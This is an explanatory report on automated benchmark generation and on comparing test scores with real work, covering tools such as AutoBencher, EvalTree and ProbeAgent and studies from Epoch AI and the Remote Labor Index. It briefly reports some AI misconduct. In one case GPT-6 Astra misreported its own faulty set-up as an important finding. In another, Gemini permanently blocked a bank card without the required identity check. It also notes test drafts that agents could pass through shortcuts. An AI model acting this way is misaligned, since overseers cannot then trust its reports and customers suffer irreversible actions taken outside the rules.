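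Lu and colleagues also asked people recruited online to check the tasks and the automatic judge's scores. These reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The judge's scores agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that were accepted, so it can be high even for a useless judge. If 75% of the answers were right, a judge that accepted everything would also score 0.86. The actual judge was somewhat lenient, and it agreed least with the reviewers on tasks they found very difficult.

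The results also depend on which model acts as the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 tasks in the same number of rounds, many of them more abstract or creative. About 20% of GPT-4o's own proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds. The number of tasks is therefore not a count of GPT-4o's abilities, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* describes a more efficient search, which divides a subject into abilities and tests the most informative ones first.

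### AutoBencher

A search can also aim for tests with particular properties. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, had GPT-4 look for topics that were important, difficult and likely to change the ranking of models. They counted a factual topic as important if its Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 views, and scored the remaining topics with the formula

score = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

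Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separation is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and the accuracies predicted from their results on existing tests.

Suppose three models score 60%, 50% and 40% on a topic, and the rank correlation is 0.5. Novelty is 0.5, difficulty is 0.4 and separation is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/3, or 0.067, so the topic scores about 1.57. Without the separation term, the search could favour topics on which the models hardly differ and random noise determines their ranking.

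In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 proposed five topics after seeing how accurately a test model had answered questions on the earlier ones. The program then chose the topic with the best score and generated a larger set of questions about it. A run cost about $15.

Li and colleagues report that the resulting tests were 22% more difficult than human-made tests such as MMLU, and that the model rankings they produced correlated 27% less with those from existing tests. Gemini Pro fell from an average rank of 6 on economics tests to 16 on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford, while the small model OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8 to 2.

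The questions in a test set may not match its topic label. Both published examples for "probability of two dependent events" involve independent events, such as rolling a die and then flipping a coin. A low score on that set would be weak evidence that a model struggles with dependent events.

### EvalTree

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for weaknesses among the items of an existing benchmark. A language model first describes the skill that each item requires. A second program turns the descriptions into vectors and groups similar ones, then divides each group into smaller groups until every item has its own branch. A language model then names the groups, starting with the smallest. The resulting tree might run from mathematics through algebra to a particular kind of equation.

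The program then works down from the top and uses a statistical test to check whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are also below the threshold. For example, if a model fails abstract algebra but does well at basic operations, the program moves on to abstract algebra instead of reporting a weakness in algebra as a whole.

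On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the items on combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry. The trigonometry items could be harder for every model, so the gap may not reflect a weakness specific to GPT-4o mini. Demand ratings or a comparison with other models would help distinguish the two explanations.

Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree on simulated models with known weaknesses, and it generally recovered these more accurately than two earlier methods. They also used the weaknesses it found in Llama 3.1 8B to generate training problems. Training on these raised the model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of general mathematics problems. This is good evidence that the weaknesses were useful to a developer, whether they came from the model or from harder questions.

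The tree can also expose a faulty test. Zeng and colleagues applied it to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In a group of prompts labelled as ethical and inclusive communication, GPT-4 ranked well below Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two much weaker models. Many of the prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over ones that refused.

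### Weaknesses that appear by chance

EvalTree tests many groups of questions, and Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of tests, though users can compensate by choosing a stricter threshold. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of 200 skill groups, and the benchmark has 50 questions per group. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about ten groups (200 × 0.05) as weak by chance. The model will typically score about 52% on the worst group, and someone who reads that group's label may well think of a convincing reason for the low score. On 50 new questions from the same group, the model should score about 70%.

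Now suppose that ten of the 200 groups really are weak, and that the test detects a real weakness 80% of the time. These are the expected numbers:

| | Groups | Look weak at first | Look weak again on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really weak | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Not weak | 190 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

More than half of the first findings are false alarms, but only about 7% of those that pass the second test are false alarms. The second test needs new questions because repeating the old ones would reproduce many of the same chance results.

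*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, an early study of such searches, warned in 2018 that small groups of examples can look problematic by chance, and compared ways to correct for this. The most common correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the findings by p-value, from smallest to largest, and finds the last position *r* at which

p ≤ *q* × *r*/*L*

Here *L* is the number of groups tested and *q* is the tolerated proportion of false discoveries. The evaluator accepts the first *r* findings. With 200 groups and *q* = 10%, the evaluator accepts a lone finding only if its p-value is 0.0005 or less.

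In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) looked for patterns in Claude Haiku 4.5's errors on 115 questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark with long documents. In one half of the data, the error rate was 36 points lower on questions about documents dense in names than on the rest. The p-value was 0.008, which looks convincing alone, but it rose to 0.28 after correction for the 34 patterns tested. In the other half of the data, the difference was only 5 points.

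The same method confirmed a pattern that the researchers had built into another test. In that test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code in a set of tables. It failed 65% of the time when this took a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the time otherwise.

Strict checks also miss real weaknesses when the samples are small. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions, the method confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. It reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 to 47 points. So although Repantis and colleagues confirmed no pattern in Claude Haiku 4.5's errors on the public benchmarks, they do not claim there was none.

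### From failures to tested explanations

Two projects from 2026 group a model's failures by their apparent cause. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, start with benchmark questions and generate new ones. Some steps move to a new topic, and others make small changes to an earlier question to see how far a weakness extends. The program decides where to look next with the formula

priority = failure rate + β√(ln *N*/*n*)

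where *n* is the number of tries in one area, *N* is the number in all the competing areas, and β controls how much the search favours areas it has hardly explored. Suppose one area has produced six failures in ten tries, another has produced one in two, and β is 0.5. Their priorities are 0.85 and 1.06, so the program tries the second area, despite its lower failure rate.

This search found 10 to 19 clusters of failures in each of four models, compared with 2 to 6 on existing benchmarks. The clusters are tentative, since in the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of the cases fitted no cluster. As with Humanity's First Exam, the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the search favours questions that cause failures.

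The follow-up is stronger because it tests the explanations on new tasks. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them do things such as run programs and edit files. They tested 22 combinations of model and software and collected 1,244 failures. Some agents planned an action but did not carry it out, and others kept researching until time ran out without writing the required file.

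For each failure, a language model proposes a cause and writes new tasks that should trigger the same mistake. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but did not save its report, a new task might require it to query a database and save the result in a different format. A mistake counts as the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks.

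Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 94 had enough new tasks to be judged. For 48 of these (51%), the mistake never recurred, and for 26 it recurred in some tasks without meeting the criterion. Only 20 (21%) met the criterion. A plausible explanation of one failure is therefore a poor predictor of what the agent will do next.

The criterion is fairly lenient, so "general behaviour" can include mistakes that the agent usually avoids. The agent gets up to three attempts at each task, and the task counts if the mistake recurs even once. An agent that made the mistake independently in 20% of attempts would have a 49% chance of making it at least once in a given task, and a 48% chance of meeting the criterion with three tasks.

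The groups of similar failures are also small, averaging about two failures each, and only 27 of the 565 include failures from more than one combination of model and software. Two people who checked 30 failures accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar but incorrect ones. The descriptions are mostly accurate, but many may not apply much beyond the cases they were based on.

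### Faulty questions and unreliable judges

Searching for questions that models fail tends to select faulty ones, because a model that answers correctly will appear to fail if the answer key is wrong. When Li and colleagues had people check AutoBencher's questions, the error rate was 5%, at the upper end of the 1 to 5% typical of human-made datasets. The rate was 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science.

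If 5% of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, those questions can account for much more than 5% of a model's failures. Suppose a model fails every question with a wrong key and 20% of the others. Out of 100 questions, it fails 5 because of the key and 19 because of its own mistakes, so 21% of its failures are false. A better model that fails only 5% of the questions with correct keys has 5 false failures and an average of 4.75 real ones, so the same answer key becomes less useful as models improve.

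Tests for agents are even easier to get wrong, because the author model must also build a working environment and a program that checks the result. *ProbeAgent* first checked that a reference solution passed each test and that doing nothing failed it, and rejected 349 of 1,451 drafts. A language model then reviewed the drafts and rejected another 638. It reported 565 drafts in which an agent could get credit through a shortcut. The automatic checks could not catch these, because neither the reference solution nor an inactive agent tries the shortcut. The counts rely on the reviewing model's judgement, but they suggest that a test can run correctly and still measure the wrong thing.

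When a program can't compute the right answer, a language model usually has to judge the tested model's answer. If the judge makes the same mistake as the tested model, it will accept the wrong answer, and the results won't show the weakness. In the survey by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the tasks, answered them and judged the open-ended answers. The judge's leniency could have come from such shared mistakes or from a general tendency to approve answers. Having a different model judge the same answers would help distinguish these explanations. The low agreement between the judge and people on very difficult tasks is also hard to interpret, because the people may have made mistakes too.

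Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Xing and colleagues have several models vote on whether the labels of generated test sentences are right. If five models each make mistakes 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the vote is unanimous even when it is wrong.

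Statistical corrections do not solve this problem either, because a correction for chance can't remove an error that the judging model makes consistently. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) controls the false discovery rate when it searches for unintended changes in a model's behaviour, but acknowledges that the model it uses to tell the behaviours apart is noisy.

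### Questions that are too hard for their author

A model that writes questions from memory can't reliably supply correct answers to problems it can't solve. Li and colleagues get around this by giving the question-writing model information the tested models don't have. It writes history questions from Wikipedia articles and answers mathematics questions by running Python programs. For tests in other languages, it writes the questions in English and has them translated. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) similarly instructs its question-writing model to include code that computes the correct answer to any mathematics or programming task.

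Some problems are also much easier to construct than to solve. A model writing a test can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors of the result, even if it couldn't factor that number itself. It can also start from a completed logic puzzle and write clues that lead to it, though a program should then check that no other solution fits.

These methods are more useful for testing abilities with checkable answers, such as recalling facts and calculating, than for testing open-ended work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one task that asked GPT-4o to design a language for a species that lives in the dark and communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues list GPT-4o's design as a success, but accept that such tasks are extremely difficult to score definitively.

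## Comparing test results with performance at real work

People who test a model's reading or arithmetic usually want to know how well it will do a job that requires those skills. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, and only 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

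The reviewers began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out papers that did not test what language models can do or that introduced no benchmark. Twenty-nine experts went through the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

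| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Compares the benchmark with similar ones | 35% |
| Compares models with people | 32% |
| Compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

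Almost half of the definitions were of disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability being tested, isolate it from others, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability. The advice on representative items matters most for predicting performance elsewhere. AIME problems, for example, are meant to be solved without a calculator, so they use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore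 a poor guide to how it will handle larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues apply the recommendations to GSM8K as an example. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but would have separated the effects of reading comprehension and reasoning, built a calculator into the test and kept some items secret. They are more cautious about using it to measure logical reasoning in general. The review shows how common good practice is, but doesn't test whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations predict real performance better than others do.

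### Epoch AI's tests of its own work

Epoch AI compared benchmark scores with real work by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. An earlier Epoch AI article, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, had proposed that people test models on their own work and repeat the test as models improve.

The first full round, in October 2026, used six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each task had a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% meant Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

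In November, Hong (2026) published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The study again covered six models, with their work graded by hand, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two had roughly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor.

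The 17-point gap is large, but it may depend on a few tasks. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference over 11 tasks, as in October, would have a margin of error of about 17 points, as large as the gap. The October results point in the same direction, since GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the index but only tied with it at work.

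Some failures came from the models' poor judgement about their own results. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's style, designed a chart too cluttered to read easily. In general, models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones.

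In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work may not help much. These observations suggest abilities to test, such as noticing that a surprising result comes from a faulty set-up, but they don't establish that the models lacked those abilities. In the ProbeAgent experiments, a plausible explanation of one failure often didn't predict the next.

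A score of 65% does not mean that models are two thirds of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that a person would still have to find and fix the remaining mistakes. Meeting all the requirements can be much harder than meeting most of them. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks based on thousands of emails, messages and other files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model tested, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

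Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably. Dropping solved tasks keeps the test useful for measuring what models can't yet do, but it lowers the average score and makes it more likely that no model will meet the standard on any remaining task. The results therefore understate how much of the staff's work the models can do.

### Basic abilities and the steps of a longer task

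Epoch AI compares one overall index with one average for real work. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison, between seven basic abilities and seven steps of a longer task. The 15 models studied acted as customer-service agents for a simulated bank and had to use software tools and follow rules about identity checks and confirmation.

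The basic abilities were understanding a task, selecting information, using knowledge, combining information, reasoning, monitoring one's own answers, and keeping to a required form. Guo and colleagues took the score for each ability from one or two benchmarks. The score for using knowledge, for example, was accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

To score the steps, a language model read 1,451 records of the agents at work, about 97 for each agent. It gave each step 0, 0.5 or 1, without seeing which model had produced the record or whether the task had succeeded. Guo and colleagues then predicted the step scores from the basic abilities. They held out one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and fitted the prediction formula to the rest. They measured predictive skill as

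skill = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions)/(squared errors from guessing the average)

A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average of the models used for fitting.

| Step | Predictive skill |
|---|---|
| Choosing the next action | 0.44 |
| Planning | 0.41 |
| Keeping track of the situation | 0.36 |
| Interpreting the customer's goal | 0.29 |
| Monitoring progress | 0.26 |
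| Recovering from mistakes | 0.18 |
| Deciding when to stop | 0.15 |

For the overall step score, the predictions had a skill of 0.37, but most of this came from one model, MiniMax M3, which scored 27 out of 100 for understanding tasks, half the score of the next-lowest model, and was also the worst agent. Without it, the published predictions had a skill of only about 0.13. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of all 15 models was also weak, at 0.17.

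The result also depends on the method's settings. Guo and colleagues chose the strength of one statistical adjustment by trying several values on all the models, including the held-out ones. The average error was 4.5 points, compared with 5.9 from guessing the average. When they chose the strength without using the held-out models, the error rose to 8.0 points, worse than guessing the average. The study is therefore weak evidence that these seven scores can predict how a new family of models will behave as agents.

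Guo and colleagues call the difference between a model's actual and predicted scores a "capability realization gap". All three Claude models scored higher than predicted, by 5 to 8 points, and so did Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell furthest below its prediction, by almost 14 points. The order of the models' overall gaps was similar on two separate groups of tasks (a correlation of 0.80).

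These gaps are weaker evidence of unused ability than their name suggests. All the predictions except MiniMax M3's fell between 61 and 69, so a model's gap mostly reflects how well it performed as an agent. A consistent gap could also mean that the benchmarks missed an ability the job requires. The Claude models' largest gaps were in recovering from mistakes, but the models' ranking by gap on that step was almost unrelated between the two groups of tasks (a correlation of 0.01).

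Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score for self-monitoring, which measures how well a model's stated confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones on factual and scientific questions. But at the bank, it had the second-lowest score for monitoring progress. Guo and colleagues restarted one conversation about a stolen card several times from the same point, and each time Gemini permanently blocked the card without the required identity check, even when the prompt told it to consider the requirements before acting. Knowing which answers are doubtful may be a different ability from checking whether an action is allowed.

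The step scores predicted success at the whole task with an average error of 4.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the scores for basic abilities. The comparison favors the step scores because they came from the same conversations as the success rates, and a model that fails to choose the right action will usually fail the task. The step scores help describe where an agent went wrong, but a company could obtain them only after watching the agent do the work.

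### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures completed paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations, took real projects from the freelance market, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the 240 projects cover 23 fields, took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. Scale AI reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

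An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and tries to complete the whole project. People then compare its work with a professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects, when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is strong evidence that progress on benchmarks has carried over to paid work, though some of the increase may come from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving newer models better software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise drafts. Claude Fable 5 also had three times the usual budget,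 at $150 per project.

The automation rate shows little about why a project failed. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Claude Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. The project would count as the same failure whether Claude lacked knowledge of jewellery, had trouble with shapes or the design software, or failed to inspect the result closely.

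The overall percentage can't distinguish between these explanations either. Suppose every project has five independent requirements. A model that meets each one 84% of the time completes 42% of the projects. A model that always meets four of them and meets the fifth 42% of the time also completes 42%. The first model needs to become more reliable at all five requirements, while the second needs to improve at only one.

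The time a project takes a person also does not show how hard it is for a model. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates did not fall as human working time rose. Models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not do some jobs that take a person much less time, such as transcribing music. These results fit poorly with time horizons, which assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for models.

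Grading is also expensive, and automating it has not worked well. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it to match people's overall verdict on four earlier models. Its scores for newer models were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. A grader has to open the 3D model in design software to notice this. The automatic judge still ranked the language models much as people did, so it can help track progress between rounds of human grading.

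### Isolating an ability or resembling real use

Real work includes demands that a test designer might not think of, such as finding out which file is current or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. A company that wants a model for a particular job will therefore learn more from testing it on a representative sample of that job's tasks than from a list of ability scores, provided the sample is large enough.

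A model's performance on one organisation's work may not predict how well it will do elsewhere. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly at software engineering. On Epoch AI's tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 came well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Both tests are meant to represent real work, but they sample different kinds of it. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect the most advanced models to matter less.

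Probing datasets can include hundreds of easy-to-produce items that differ in one feature, with controls to show whether that feature causes the failures. A developer who knows that a model misreads negations has something specific to fix. But a model that passes the negation items may still misread a negation in a long document, where it is one detail among thousands. A failure on the probing dataset may also matter little in use. BERT failed many of CheckList's negation items but handled most real film reviews that contained a negation.

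ADeLe's demand ratings partly connect test results with performance at real work, but they predicted success less well on unfamiliar benchmarks than on familiar tasks. They also predicted success on individual questions, whereas an agent's early mistakes can change what it has to do later.

### A design that joins the two

An evaluator could use both kinds of test on the same job. Suppose that the job is to write monthly sales reports from a company's files, which requires finding the right figures, doing the calculations and writing up the results. The evaluator would:

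1. Write a probing dataset for each of the three abilities, using the company's own kinds of files and including control items.
2. Test the models on these datasets and use the scores to predict how often each model will produce an acceptable report.
3. Have the models write whole reports for months that the datasets did not use, and have people grade them without knowing which model wrote which.
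4. Repeat the reports with help, such as supplying the right figures or the finished calculations.

Step 4 tests whether the suspected weakness limits the work. Suppose a model scores 57% on the probing dataset for finding figures, 90% on the one for calculations and 78% on the one for writing. If errors in the three abilities are independent and any mistake makes the report fail, the model should succeed at the report 40% of the time (0.57 × 0.90 × 0.78). If it is given the right figures, it should succeed 70% of the time (0.90 × 0.78). The table compares these predictions with invented results for two models that had the same probing scores.

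| Help given | Predicted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Right figures | 70% | 44% | 70% |
| Finished calculations | 44% | 28% | 28% |

Without help, both models do worse than predicted. Model B does as well as predicted when it is given the right figures, so the probing dataset probably made finding them too easy. Model A falls short by about the same proportion in every condition. Its problem is more likely in the writing or in something none of the datasets measured, such as keeping track of a long task.

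Guo and colleagues ran a related experiment on their banking agents. They corrected or damaged one step, let the agent continue, and compared the result with an unedited run. In most groups of cases, the average score did not change. Correcting the name of a tool led to success in one of two runs, and correcting a written plan had no effect because the agent still took the same action. Supplying the finished result of a step, as in the sales-report design, would be a stronger intervention than editing the agent's text.

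The design needs more tasks than most tests of real work include. Even if the predicted 40% were exact, the evaluator would need about 80 independent reports to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true rate was 25%. Repeated runs of the same report would not count towards that total. People would also have to grade every version, so the evaluator might offer help only with the abilities that seem weakest.

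The evaluator should record the predictions before anyone grades the reports, and compare them with predictions from a single benchmark average. Guo and colleagues compared their seven scores only with guessing the average of other models, so their results don't show whether one overall score would have predicted as well. If the separate scores predict the reports' grades no better than the benchmark average, the extra tests may still help a developer find faults, but they give a customer little reason to choose a different model.
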